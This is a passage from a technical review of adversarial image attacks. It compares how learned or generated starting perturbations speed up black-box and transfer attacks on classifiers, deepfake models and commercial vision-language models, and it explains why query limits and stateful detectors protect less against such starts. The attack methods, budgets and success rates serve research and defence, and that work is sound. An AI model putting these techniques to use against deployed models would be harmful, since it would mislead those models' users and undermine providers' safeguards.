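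| Images attacked (N) | GANimation | StarGAN |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,287 | 600 |
| 1,000 | 337 | 182 |
| 3,000 | 266 | 151 |
| 100,000 | 232 | 136 |
| Any number, generic directions | 551 | 444 |

Finding the components takes extra queries, but the method's total falls below plain SimBA's after about 330 images on GANimation and 151 on StarGAN. Ruiz and colleagues ran 3,000 attacks on GANimation and 1,000 on StarGAN, and the method used 52% and 59% fewer queries in total than plain SimBA. It therefore suits an organisation that protects pictures for many people, but not someone with ten photographs. The overhead can be smaller than the formula suggests, because the leaking set may be part of the collection that needs protecting, and a successful attack in the first phase already protects its image.

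Query counts varied widely between images. On GANimation, half the images needed fewer than 20 queries, so the other half must have averaged about 450 to give the overall mean of 231. That is not far below plain SimBA's mean of 551. The second half may simply be harder photographs, but the components seem to be almost enough on their own for some images and to help much less with the rest.

Ruiz and colleagues explain the result by weaknesses specific to each network, which make successful perturbations for different faces resemble each other. Part of the gain could also come from spreading changes over the whole image. Ruiz and colleagues describe SimBA as changing single pixel values, but *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* had already found that steps along wave patterns affect a classifier more than pixel steps of the same size. Wave patterns need no leaking phase, so a baseline that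 used them would have shown how much of the gain comes from the particular network's weaknesses and how much from the spread.

### Why a good start is worth more here

A single gradient evaluation gives an attacker the best sign for all 49,152 values of the image, but an attacker who sees only a score learns how the loss changes in one direction per query. In n dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√n with the gradient, which is 0.0045 for this image size. If a learned component has a cosine of 0.1, a small step along it raises the loss about 22 times as much as an equally long step in a typical random direction, for the same one or two queries. This advantage exists even if the loss is perfectly linear, when an attacker with gradients gains nothing from a learned start because FGSM is already optimal.

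Attackers who get only the predicted label have a harder task, since small steps usually leave the label unchanged. Many label-only attacks therefore pick a direction, measure how far along it the label changes, and then look for a direction in which that distance is shorter. Each measurement is a binary search, which takes ten queries to narrow a range of length 1 to about 0.001. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* that computing a single value of the objective this way takes many queries.

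According to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, an attacker typically samples 200 random changes to the direction to improve it, so each gradient estimate takes at least 200 queries. A starting perturbation that saves ten steps saves ten gradient evaluations for an attacker who has the weights, and 2,000 or more queries for one who has only labels. With a limit of 100 queries, the second attacker can't complete even one such estimate, so the outcome depends almost entirely on the starting perturbation.

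The first direction is harder to find in a targeted attack, because a random perturbation that changes the label rarely produces the label the attacker wants. *GuidedRay* (2026) calls finding this direction a major bottleneck in itself.

Diehl, Brunner and Knoll (2019), in *Copy and Paste*, measured how much the starting point matters in a targeted label-only attack on the ImageNet network Inception-v3. The usual start was the image of the target class closest to the original. They instead started from the original image with a small patch from a target-class image pasted in. The median number of queries fell from 5,485 to 1,541, including the queries spent on finding the start, and to 1,028 after they tuned the attack to suit the new start. They built a separate start for each image, so the experiment doesn't show whether a shared one would work.

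### A universal pattern as the start of a label-only attack

In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) started the Sign Flip Attack from a targeted universal perturbation that they had learned without querying the network under attack. The Sign Flip Attack is a label-only method that repeatedly flips the signs of a few entries of a perturbation. Against an ImageNet ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 16/255, this starting point reduced the mean number of queries per image from 10,522 to 2,350, and half of the tested images needed at most 12.

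As with the learned components, the saving in queries is very uneven. If half the images needed at most 12 queries, the rest must have averaged about 4,700. In a separate test at the same budget, the unadapted pattern moved 35% of images to the target class on ResNet networks. Many of the easy images probably needed little or no further search, and much of the value of this start comes from the strength of the universal pattern.

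Starting from a universal pattern should therefore help less where such patterns are weak. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues' unadapted patterns reached the target class on 87% to 99% of images with ordinary networks, but on only 15% to 30% with networks whose defences included adversarial training. They measured the reduction in queries on one undefended network, and it would probably be much smaller on a robust one.

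### What this means for query limits

A company that offers a model online can cap the number of queries per user. The protection this gives depends on where the attacker starts, as results from Diehl and colleagues illustrate. The table shows the share of their attacks that succeeded within a given number of queries, before they tuned the attack.

| Query limit | Closest image as start | Pasted patch as start |
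|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 38% |
| 2,500 | 25% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 72% | 88% |

A limit of 1,000 queries stops 91% of the attacks with the usual start and 62% with the better one. The limit would have to be below 12 queries to stop at least half of the attacks on that ResNet-50 that use the universal start of Xu and colleagues, and ordinary customers would constantly reach it. A company that sets its limit from the mean query count of a published attack will overestimate its protection, because the hardest images account for most of the mean. The share of attacks that succeed within the limit is a better guide.

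Other defences look for suspicious sequences of queries instead of counting queries. Lee, Fang and Chang's *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) first groups similar images, then checks whether the model's confidence scores for them depend on one another over time. The scores are dependent in an attack because the attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers. Frames from a surveillance camera also resemble each other but lack this dependence. The detector caught every attack sequence from four standard query attacks and wrongly flagged at most 6% of harmless ones, compared with 42% for an earlier detector. But both steps rely on a run of related queries, which a good starting point shortens, and a detector has much less evidence from twelve queries than from ten thousand.

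Limiting repeated queries about the same image doesn't necessarily stop the offline phase. In *You Only Query Once*, Willmott, Sahu and colleagues (2021) learned universal perturbations with only one or two queries per image. They needed tens of thousands of different images for ImageNet networks, so a limit on total queries would still slow an attacker down. Adversarial training addresses the problem more directly because it weakens the shared patterns that make the short attacks possible.

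With deepfake services, the attackers are people trying to protect their photographs, and the provider's query limits obstruct them. Ruiz and colleagues wanted to use few queries partly so that providers would be less likely to notice. A deepfake provider can't hide its output the way a classifier's owner can hide confidence scores, because the edited picture is the product. But it can change the model, and the protectors might then have to repeat the leaking phase.

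## One meta-learned start for many targets

A query limit does not stop transfer attacks, in which the commercial model receives only the finished picture. Lu et al. (2026) attacked three commercial vision-language models this way in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*. The attacker chooses a target image, such as a photograph of a child eating cake, and wants the model to describe that scene whatever picture it receives. One universal perturbation can do this for every picture, but each new target needs a new perturbation.

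Lu et al. therefore learned a single starting point and adapted it to each target. This adaptation produces another universal perturbation, whereas Yuan and colleagues adapted theirs to a single image.

### The attack on one target

The attacker reads gradients from CLIP models, networks that learn to match pictures with captions. The image encoder F of a CLIP model turns a picture into a vector, and pictures with similar content get similar vectors. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) presents an image-specific attack, FOA-Attack, which includes the loss

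L = 1 − cos( F(x + δ), F(t) )

where t is the target image. Lowering L brings the vector of the perturbed picture closer to that of the target.

Lu et al. minimize a loss of this kind over 20 source images at once, with gradient-sign steps of 1/255 and a perturbation budget of 16/255. To stabilize the gradient, they also compare the perturbed image with several crops of the target and focus on the image patches that the encoder can match most reliably.

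The tests covered GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 100 target images. For each target, the perturbation was computed on 20 source images and tested on 30 others. To score an attempt, the commercial model captions the target and the perturbed image, and a language model rates the similarity of the captions from 0 to 1. A rating above 0.3 counts as a success.

### The Reptile update

The start δ₀ comes from Reptile, a meta-learning method that Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) introduced in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*. Each target image is one task:

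```
δ₀ ← 0
repeat 125 times:
    draw 16 target images
    for each target b:
        draw 20 source images
        δ_b ← 5 passes of the attack on target b, starting from δ₀
    δ₀ ← clip( δ₀ + η · (average of the δ_b − δ₀), −ε, ε )
```

The last line moves the starting perturbation part of the way towards the average of the sixteen adapted perturbations, whereas Metzen and colleagues moved each stored patch towards a single adapted patch.

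MAML needs a second-derivative factor (I − αH) for every inner step, which, as Nichol and colleagues point out, makes it poorly suited to adaptation with many steps. Reptile uses only the start and end points of the inner loop. If the inner steps are plain gradient steps, the difference between these points is the step size times the sum of the inner gradients, so Reptile needs no second derivatives.

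In the earlier example with a single weight θ and two tasks whose optima are at 0 and 3, Reptile gets some, but not all, of the benefit of optimising for the adapted result. With one inner step, it settles at θ = 1, the point with the lowest average loss before any adaptation. Nichol and colleagues show that this holds in general, since one-step Reptile is the same as ordinary training on all tasks together. With two inner steps it settles at about 1.29, and with very many at 1.5, halfway between the optima. After one step of adaptation, the average loss is 0.14 from θ = 1.5, 0.25 from θ = 1, and zero from θ = 3, the best start for one step.

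#### Why several steps change the start

Nichol and colleagues expanded the update for k inner steps of size α. On average it contains two main parts:

- k times the gradient of the average loss, which moves the start towards the solution of ordinary training
- ½k(k − 1)α times a term that increases the inner product between gradients from different batches of the same task

The second part disappears when k = 1. Otherwise, it steers training towards starts from which a step on one batch also helps with another. In the attack of Lu et al., the batches of one task contain different source images with the same target, so such a start would reduce the disagreement between images' gradients that makes a universal perturbation weaker than an image-specific one.

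That reading applies only loosely, because the expansion describes plain gradient steps and the attack takes sign steps. The expansion also holds only when αk is small, and the algorithm as printed makes 500 updates, in five passes over every pairing of 20 source images with five views of the target (four crops and one chosen by the encoder's attention). Nichol and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation, that Reptile looks for a point close to the solutions of all tasks, but they take it much less seriously than the expansion.

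Lu et al. use the same adaptation procedure in learning and testing, so their test matches the learning better than Yuan and colleagues' did. Only the number of passes differs, with five in learning and 50 to 300 in the test.

The paper uses the symbol η for both the step size of the inner attack and the weight in the Reptile update, and sets it to 1/255. With that weight, each round would move the start only 0.4% of the way to the average, and after 125 rounds no entry could exceed about 6 of the 16 levels that the budget allows. The actual weight may well have been larger, but anyone trying to reproduce the result would first have to determine it.

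### Speed and final strength

The next table gives success rates on GPT-4o, in per cent, after different numbers of adaptation passes. The attack is otherwise the same in both cases.

| Passes | Unseen, learned start | Unseen, from zero | Gap | Seen, learned start | Seen, from zero | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 54.7 | 25.0 | 29.7 | 77.5 | 45.5 | 32.0 |
| 100 | 56.3 | 42.3 | 14.0 | 83.0 | 68.0 | 15.0 |
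| 200 | 59.7 | 48.0 | 11.7 | 87.0 | 77.5 | 9.5 |
| 300 | 61.7 | 52.0 | 9.7 | 85.5 | 80.5 | 5.0 |

Fifty passes from the learned start did better on unseen images than 300 passes from zero, so the start makes adaptation at least six times faster at that level of success. The gap narrows with more passes, but at 300 it was still 7.7 points on Gemini 2.0 and 5 points on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GPT-4o, success from zero was still rising by four points per hundred passes, so a longer run might have closed more of the gap. It is therefore unclear whether the learned start leads to a better final perturbation or only reaches an equally good one sooner.

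At 300 passes, the gap is about half as large on seen images as on unseen ones, so the learned start improves how well the perturbation generalises more than how well it fits the 20 source images.

Learning the start takes 125 × 16 × 5 = 10,000 passes of 20 source images each. An attacker who then stops after 50 passes instead of 300 saves 250 passes per target, so learning the start reduces the total only for more than 40 targets. For 100 targets, the total is 15,000 passes with the learned start and 30,000 without it, and the learned start has a slightly higher success rate. Reaching the full 61.7% success rate on those targets takes 40,000 passes, a third more than starting from zero.

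#### What else could explain the gain

The published algorithm learns the start from tasks drawn from the same pool of targets it later adapts to, so the start has already been trained on the test targets. With 100 targets in the pool, 2,000 draws would visit each target 20 times on average, for a total of 100 passes per target, twice the length of the shortest adaptation in the table. The start averages over all the targets, so it can retain only a little information about each, but the ablation can't separate the benefit of a generally useful start from the benefit of that retained information.

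This doesn't matter to an attacker with a fixed list of targets, who would learn the start on exactly that list. But if the start works only for the targets it was learned on, an attacker whose targets change has to run the 10,000 passes again for each new list.

The ablation is also probably smaller than the main experiment. Its success rates for GPT-4o and Gemini all correspond to whole numbers of images out of 300 for unseen images and out of 200 for seen ones. With 30 unseen and 20 seen images per target, this suggests ten targets. The 9.7-point lead on GPT-4o would then be 29 images out of 300. Images that share a target also share a perturbation, so attacks on them tend to succeed or fail together. This makes the lead much less certain than the one after 50 passes, which would be 89 images.

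More data could also explain part of the gain. Each target gets 20 source images, but learning the start draws a new 20 for every task. If those come from a larger pool, the start is trained on far more images than the attack from zero uses. A fair comparison would give the attack from zero more source images at the same total computation.

The table compares the meta-learned start only with a start of zero. A universal perturbation for a different target would be a harder baseline, since it already contains whatever large-scale structure moves CLIP vectors. In *PrivMark*, even a generator built to produce a different start for each image ended up producing nearly the same pattern every time, which suggests that one shared direction can provide most of a start's benefit.

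The gradients give some reason to expect a learned start to help. According to *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), matching random crops of two images produces gradients that vary widely and are nearly orthogonal. An attack that relies on such gradients needs many steps to accumulate the component they share. A start averaged over thousands of runs may already contain part of that component.

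### Fitting a few pictures or working on all of them

The attacker can also choose how many source images to use. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for the full attack with the learned start.

| Source images | GPT-4o, seen | GPT-4o, unseen | Gemini 2.0, unseen | Claude Sonnet 4.5, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 98.0 | 27.0 | 25.0 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 87.0 | 42.3 | 40.0 | 12.8 |
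| 20 | 85.5 | 61.7 | 56.7 | 15.0 |

The plain universal method, which uses FOA-Attack's optimisation but shares one perturbation across all the source images, shows the same pattern on GPT-4o. With two source images, it reached 90.0% on seen images and 3.7% on unseen ones. With twenty, it reached 66.7% and 38.0%. A learned start evidently doesn't remove the need for varied source images, since the full attack with two did far worse on unseen images than the plain method with twenty.

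Success on unseen images was still rising steeply at 20 source images, the most tested. Going from 10 to 20 added 19 points on GPT-4o, twice what the learned start added at 300 passes. Lu et al. justify the small number by the few images that usually come with each target, but any photographs will do, even ones that don't resemble the target, and an attacker can easily find thousands. The limit is computation, because each extra image makes every pass longer. An attacker with few targets would probably do better to use the computation for the 10,000 offline passes on more source images instead.

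The next table compares the method with others, which puts the drawbacks of universality in context. Every universal attack in the table that learns from source images used 20 of them.

| Method | GPT-4o, seen | GPT-4o, unseen | Gemini 2.0, seen | Gemini 2.0, unseen | Claude Sonnet 4.5, seen | Claude Sonnet 4.5, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOA-Attack, image-specific | 93.0 | 3.3 | 85.4 | 3.1 | 18.0 | 2.6 |
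| Universal pattern of Xu and colleagues | 15.0 | 17.9 | 15.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 | 10.9 |
| Plain universal method | 66.7 | 38.0 | 61.3 | 36.8 | 13.8 | 8.7 |
| Full attack from zero | 80.5 | 52.0 | 70.0 | 49.0 | 24.5 | 10.0 |
| Full attack, learned start | 85.5 | 61.7 | 75.5 | 56.7 | 25.0 | 15.9 |

FOA-Attack was the best image-specific method on GPT-4o, but a perturbation it computes for one picture is nearly useless on another. Its 3.3% success rate on other pictures may be little more than the share of unrelated pictures whose captions happen to pass the judge. Xu and colleagues' pattern, which takes its target from text, was weak on both seen and unseen images and did no better on the seen ones.

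On unseen images, the full attack beat the plain universal method by 23.7 points against GPT-4o. The crops and patch selection account for 14 of those points and the learned start for the other 9.7. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the universal perturbations even beat FOA-Attack on the seen images, 25.0% to 18.0%. This may be because a perturbation that must work on 20 images at once relies less on quirks of the CLIP models, but the rates on Claude are low enough that a few images can noticeably change them.

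The universal attack makes up for its lower success rate by being reusable. On an A100 graphics card, FOA-Attack took 217 minutes for 100 images, about two minutes each, and M-Attack, a simpler image-specific method, took 90 minutes. A universal perturbation saves that time on every further image, but on GPT-4o it succeeds roughly a third less often.

### How much a success means

A cut-off of 0.3 is lenient. The FOA-Attack paper counts an attempt as successful only above 0.5, the level at which it considers the two pictures to have the same subject. Its attack succeeds on GPT-4o 94.8% of the time with a cut-off of 0.3 and 75.1% with a cut-off of 0.5. An attack with a 60% success rate in one paper may therefore be no weaker than one with 90% in another.

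A stricter cut-off would reduce the universal perturbations' success rate more. On unseen images, the full attack on GPT-4o had an average similarity of 0.27, compared with 0.57 for FOA-Attack on seen images. It scored above 0.3 in 61.7% of attempts. At most about 45% of attempts could have reached 0.5, even if every failure scored zero and every success below 0.5 scored just above 0.3, and the true share is probably much lower.

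A keyword test leads to the same conclusion. People had labelled each target with three keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and Lu et al. counted how many the model's caption of the perturbed picture matched. GPT-4o's captions of unseen pictures matched at least one keyword in 52.0% of cases, at least two in 34.5% and all three in 9.9%. A typical success gets part of the target scene into the caption, which may be enough to make a model misreport what is in a picture, but not to dictate a detailed description.

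Success also depends on the perturbation budget. With the lenient cut-off, M-Attack succeeded against GPT-4o on 95% of images at 16/255, 82% at 8/255 and 26% at 4/255. Universal perturbations start from lower success rates, so a smaller drop would make them ineffective. The 61.7% is therefore little evidence of how well perturbations work at the budgets researchers use to test robust classifiers.

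GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 are also several generations old, but image-specific attacks still transfer to newer models. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* averages gradients over several crops, as Lu et al. do, and raised success from 40% to 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol, from 40% to 60% on GPT-6 Astra and from 85% to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been by far the hardest of the three models for Lu et al. to attack, so one model's resistance doesn't reliably predict that of the next model in its family. If universal perturbations lose as much success on the newer GPT models as they did on GPT-4o, roughly four in ten attempts would succeed on them, and the value of a learned start would again depend on how many targets the attacker has.

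## Generators that produce a starting perturbation for each image

A meta-learned start is the same for every image. A network that takes the image as input could compute a different start for each one, using a few forward passes. Jia and colleagues did this in adversarial training, where the generator had to adapt as the classifier changed. In November 2026, two research groups did it against fixed models. Each trained a generator once, offline, and then refined its output with ordinary gradient steps on every new image.

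*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes how a model can learn to predict solutions to new optimisation problems when many similar ones need solving, which spreads the computation over all of them. The simplest such prediction is MAML's single starting point, which is trained to work well after the gradient steps that follow. An ordinary warm start is trained to be a good solution by itself, without regard to those steps, and both of the 2026 generators were trained this way. Amos cites a comparison in statistical modelling where training through the refinement steps worked better, but neither group reports trying that on perturbations.

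### PrivMark: the same goal for every photograph

Vision-language models often mention a person's age, gender, race, eye colour or weight when asked to describe a photograph. *PrivMark* changes the photograph before its owner posts it, so that models leave these traits out or decline to give them. Each photograph gets its own perturbation with a budget of 26/255. The owner computes it once and doesn't change it for later questions or models.

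The method works on the model's hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes for each piece of the input. The researchers collected 4,397 pairs of answers that differ only in whether they mention a trait, and averaged the difference between the hidden states of the two answers. The result is a steering vector v. Pushing the hidden states along it makes the model less likely to mention the traits. Another 4,526 pairs, each with a refusal and a compliant answer, gave a steering vector for direct questions about a trait. For each photograph x, PGD then looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

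−cos( H(x + δ) − H(x), v )

added up over a few layers, where H stands for the hidden states. A penalty discourages shifts in other directions. PGD takes 100 steps with momentum, and it begins from

δ₀ = clip( a · u + G(x), −ε, ε )

Here u is a universal perturbation computed in advance by gradient aggregation, a is a learned number and G is a small network with about 1.5 million weights. G cuts the image into 196 patches, exchanges information between them and outputs a pattern for each patch. G is trained to shift hidden states along the description vector.

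#### Starts that are nearly identical

The starts that G produced hardly differed from one photograph to another. Starts for different photographs had a mean cosine similarity of 0.952, and 93.6% of their total energy (the sum of their squared values) lay along a single direction. The typical start had a Euclidean length of 6.26, and the average of all the starts had a length of 6.12. The average would have been much shorter if the starts had pointed in different directions.

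These figures largely measure the same thing. If all the starts were equally long, their average cosine would be the square of 6.12/6.26, or 0.956. G's patches add up to a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. At that size, a length of 6.26 is about 4 pixel levels per value, and each start differs from the average start by less than 1 level per value.

The researchers describe this as the generator collapsing to a nearly universal perturbation. That may overstate what G learned, because the formula already adds the same pattern u to every start. If a is large and G's output is small, the starts will look alike no matter how much G's output varies between images. The researchers report the similarity of the complete starts, but not of G's outputs alone.

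#### What the start adds

The researchers measured suppression and refusal rate. Suppression is the relative drop in words about the traits when the model describes a photograph, counting only photographs where it used such words before the perturbation. The refusal rate is the share of direct questions about a trait that the model declines to answer. Starting PGD from zero lowered both by 4 to 8 percentage points at the same amount of computation. The rest of the description and the model's accuracy on unrelated questions didn't change measurably.

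This is a modest gain. When the researchers retrained the generator with seven random seeds, the standard deviation of suppression and refusal reached 3.1 points on some models. A gain of 4 points is not far above the noise on those models, and the researchers don't say which models gained 4 points and which gained 8.

As the step size falls from about 2 levels to 0.2, 100 steps of PGD can move a value by about 114 levels. A value that starts at zero needs only 26 to reach the limit, so the generator's start doesn't help by shortening the distance. The researchers explain the benefit by proposing that PGD from the shared direction ends in a better local optimum than it otherwise finds in the same number of steps. A longer run from zero would test this. With the generator, suppression on LLaVA-1.5 kept rising up to 500 steps, so a zero start with 150 or 200 steps might well catch up. PrivMark's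 evaluation therefore shows better protection for the same computation but no measured saving in time.

Because the starts are so similar, the researchers recommend dropping G and starting from the universal pattern u alone. They expect this to recover most of the gain, but all their published results use the full generator, and they leave the comparison for later work. Their expectation is reasonable, since the part of the start that depends on the photograph amounts to less than 1 level per value. But it depends on the shared direction being u itself, and G could also have added a constant pattern of its own. The average of the generated starts would be a safer universal start, because it contains everything they have in common.

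Dropping G would simplify the method but not make it noticeably faster, because one pass through G takes little time compared with the 100 steps. Those steps take 12 to 15 seconds per photograph on a server graphics card, since each needs a forward and a backward pass through a model with about 7 billion weights. Protecting the 400 test photographs took about 80 minutes per model for each of the two goals.

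#### Protection against a method that starts from zero

The closest competitor is ImageProtector, from *Leave My Images Alone* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It has no learned component. It starts from a zero perturbation and optimises each photograph so that the model refuses to answer any question. The table gives results for descriptions from PrivMark's evaluation, in per cent. "Other questions" means accuracy on questions unrelated to the traits.

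| Model | Suppression, PrivMark | Suppression, ImageProtector | Other questions, no protection | Other questions, PrivMark | Other questions, ImageProtector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.8 | 62.6 | 62.3 | 47.6 | 34.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 69.4 | 96.5 | 63.1 | 50.0 | 27.3 |
| InternVL3 | 85.9 | 45.2 | 60.6 | 45.5 | 49.0 |

On LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, ImageProtector suppresses more because the model refuses to answer most questions, which also ruins its answers to harmless ones. This difference comes mainly from the loss, so it doesn't show how much the starting perturbation helps. The 4 to 8 points from the zero-start test are better evidence of that.

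The protection is also weaker on models other than the one that supplied the gradients. Perturbations made with LLaVA-1.5 lowered trait words on three commercial models by only 2.6 to 7.1 points more than random noise of the same size. Mild JPEG compression, which photo-sharing sites routinely apply, cut the refusal rate on LLaVA-1.5 from 72.7% to 44.8%.

### SPARK: a new goal for every pair

In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied a transfer attack with a target picture that changes each time. The attack is like that of Lu et al., but each perturbation has to work on only one source picture. The attacker computes the perturbation on three public image encoders, two CLIP models and DINOv2, with a budget of 16/255.

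Their generator, SPARK, builds a perturbation in K = 4 passes through the same network. It starts from random noise δ₀ within the budget and keeps an unbounded number h for every pixel value:

h₀ = arctanh( δ₀ / ε )

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + G( x, z, tanh(hₖ), k )

δₖ₊₁ = ε · tanh( hₖ₊₁ )

Here x is the source picture, and z joins the vectors that the three encoders produce for the target picture. The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, so the perturbation stays within the budget without clipping. With a budget of 16 levels, if one value of h starts at 0 and the network adds 0.5 to it in each pass, the corresponding perturbation is 7.4, 12.2, 14.5 and 15.4 levels after the first four passes.

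SPARK computes the next change from only the two pictures and the current perturbation, whereas the recurrent rule of Zhao et al. uses a gradient for the new pair.

G is a U-Net with 9.8 million weights. It shrinks the picture in stages and then enlarges it again, with a transformer at the narrowest point to pass information between distant regions. Without any gradient steps afterwards, SPARK succeeded on 42.2% of pairs with one pass, 53.4% with four and 54.9% with six. A wider network that used about as much computation in one pass as the original did in four reached 43.7%, so the extra passes helped more than the extra width. Giving each of the four passes its own weights raised the total to 39.1 million and lowered success to 50.8%, even though the training loss was lower. Shahgir and colleagues suspect that the larger network fitted the three encoders too closely.

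#### Training

SPARK takes its training loss from *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which presents PRAF-Attack, the strongest image-specific attack that SPARK had to improve on. The loss falls as the perturbed image's final encoder vectors approach the target's. It also compares selected intermediate layers patch by patch, keeping only the 60% of patches that already match best, because source and target rarely have the same layout. SPARK averages this loss over all its passes.

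Shahgir and colleagues trained on 800 ImageNet classes and held out the other 200. They matched each source class with one fixed target class and drew 63 image pairs for each match, for a total of 50,400. Training processed 8.2 million samples, so it used each pair about 160 times with different random crops.

The fixed matching makes the test on seen classes easier than it sounds. If training always pairs pictures of one class with the same target class, the generator can learn a pattern for that pair of classes, and the test pictures from seen classes appear to be paired the same way. Testing seen classes in new pairs would have shown how much the generator depends on the target picture.

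### How much the generated start improves an attack

Shahgir and colleagues replaced the random start of three existing attacks with SPARK's output and left everything else unchanged. The attacks were PRAF-Attack, MPCAttack and M-Attack-V2 (from *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*). The table gives the average success rate, in per cent, over six open models after 300 steps. ObjectNet is a separate collection of object photographs, from which they removed the classes used in training.

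| Attack | Seen classes, random | Seen classes, SPARK | Unseen classes, random | Unseen classes, SPARK | ObjectNet, random | ObjectNet, SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAF-Attack | 61.6 | 69.0 | 58.8 | 66.6 | 43.0 | 52.0 |
| MPCAttack | 48.5 | 59.9 | 44.7 | 57.8 | 31.6 | 40.9 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 50.5 | 65.8 | 49.7 | 64.5 | 30.7 | 45.4 |

On seen classes, the generated starting perturbation raised the success rate of PRAF-Attack by 7.4 points, MPCAttack by 11.4 and M-Attack-V2 by 15.3. An attack counts as successful here if the caption similarity is at least 0.5, a stricter threshold than the 0.3 used by Lu et al.

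PRAF-Attack's gain of 7.4 points is the best estimate of what a start contributes. SPARK was trained with PRAF-Attack's loss, so the start and the refinement optimize the same objective. For MPCAttack and M-Attack-V2, the start also brings in a better loss, and part of their improvement would probably appear if they switched to that loss. SPARK's output alone succeeded on 53.4% of pairs, more than either of these two attacks did after 300 steps from a random start.

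SPARK also helped a stronger version of PRAF-Attack that uses five encoders, although the generator was trained with three. Success on the open models rose from 72.6% to 76.2% for seen classes. On three frontier models, it rose from 31.9% to 36.8% for GPT-6.1 Sol, from 69.1% to 72.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 45.5% to 50.7% for Gemini 4 Argon. The choice of judge affects such small gains. With GPT-6.1 Terra, which gives higher scores, the gain on the open models was 2.9 points instead of 3.7.

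#### Steps and computation per image

Shahgir and colleagues measure computation in TFLOPs (trillions of arithmetic operations). SPARK needs 0.09 TFLOPs to encode the target and 0.071 for each pass, so generating a start with four passes takes about 0.37. A 300-step PRAF-Attack run takes 57.0, or 0.19 per step, so generating a start takes about as much computation as two gradient steps. The table shows PRAF-Attack on seen classes. The computation for 50 and 600 steps is estimated, assuming that it grows in proportion to the number of steps.

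| Gradient steps | Success, random start | Computation, random start | Success, SPARK start | Computation, SPARK start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 53.4% | 0.4 |
| 50 | – | – | 63.4% | 9.9 |
| 300 | 61.6% | 57.0 | 69.0% | 57.4 |
| 600 | 66.8% | 114.0 | 70.2% | 114.4 |

Fifty steps from the generated start did slightly better than 300 from a random one, with less than a fifth of the computation. The generated start's lead narrowed from 7.4 points at 300 steps to 3.4 at 600, and the attack from a random start was still improving faster, so a much longer run might close the gap. When Shahgir and colleagues pooled the three test sets, the lead at 600 steps ranged from 1.7 to 4.1 points across the six models, and on two of them it could have been due to chance.

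The advantage that remains at 300 steps reflects more than the early steps saved by the generated start. PRAF-Attack changes each value by 1 level per step, so it can move any value from one end of the budget to the other in 32 steps. The 300 steps were enough to erase the start completely, but evidently they didn't. The gradients near the generated start must lead to better perturbations, or at least to ones that transfer better to models outside the set of encoders.

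PRAF-Attack's schedule may even fail to use part of the information in the starting perturbation. It first compares the picture with a copy of the target reduced to 56 by 56 pixels, then with sharper copies in two further stages. Wang and colleagues designed this schedule for starting perturbations that contain no information, so skipping the coarse stage might make better use of SPARK.

#### When the training pays off

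Training SPARK took 13.1 million TFLOPs, as much as 230,000 runs of the three-encoder attack. Shahgir and colleagues calculate that, for the five-encoder attack, the generator saves enough computation to make up for its training after about 22,000 images. That attack takes 893 TFLOPs per image, and 100 steps from SPARK's output roughly match 300 from a random start. For the three-encoder attack, taking 50 steps instead of 300 saves about 47 TFLOPs per image, so the same calculation gives about 278,000 images. An attacker with a few thousand images would therefore use less computation by running the ordinary attack than by training a generator. However, Shahgir and colleagues have released theirs, so many users don't need to train one.

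### The generator on its own

SPARK can be used alone, without the gradient steps. It then needs 0.37 TFLOPs per image, about 150 times less computation than MPCAttack, and succeeds more often on seen classes. However, it generalises much less well than PRAF-Attack from a random start, which learns nothing in advance. SPARK's success rate fell from 53.4% on seen classes to 40.8% on unseen ones and 19.9% on ObjectNet, while PRAF-Attack's fell only from 61.6% to 58.8% and 43.0%.

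Yet SPARK was no less useful as a starting point where it succeeded less often as an attack. It added 7.4 points to PRAF-Attack on seen classes, 7.8 on unseen ones and 9.0 on ObjectNet. One possible reason is that a pattern that fails by itself can still move the image part of the way towards the target. Another is that much of the benefit doesn't depend on the particular target, and some structure common to all of SPARK's patterns makes the attack easier to continue. Starting the attack from a pattern that SPARK made for a different pair would separate the two explanations, but Shahgir and colleagues don't report this test.

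#### A smaller budget

The patterns don't survive a reduction in size. Shahgir and colleagues took the generator trained at 16/255 and tried to use it at 8/255 in three ways:

- Halving every value of the finished pattern gave 2.6% success.
- Clipping the finished pattern to 8 levels gave 3.8%.
- Clipping after every pass, so that the next pass could respond to the change, gave 5.3%.

Every attack does worse with a smaller budget, and PRAF-Attack reached only 22.5% success at 8/255. That is still about a third of its success at 16/255, while SPARK kept at most a tenth. The generator learned combinations of changes that work at full strength, and scaling a combination down doesn't produce a weaker version of the same effect. It would in a linear model, so this is more evidence that these networks are strongly nonlinear within the budget.

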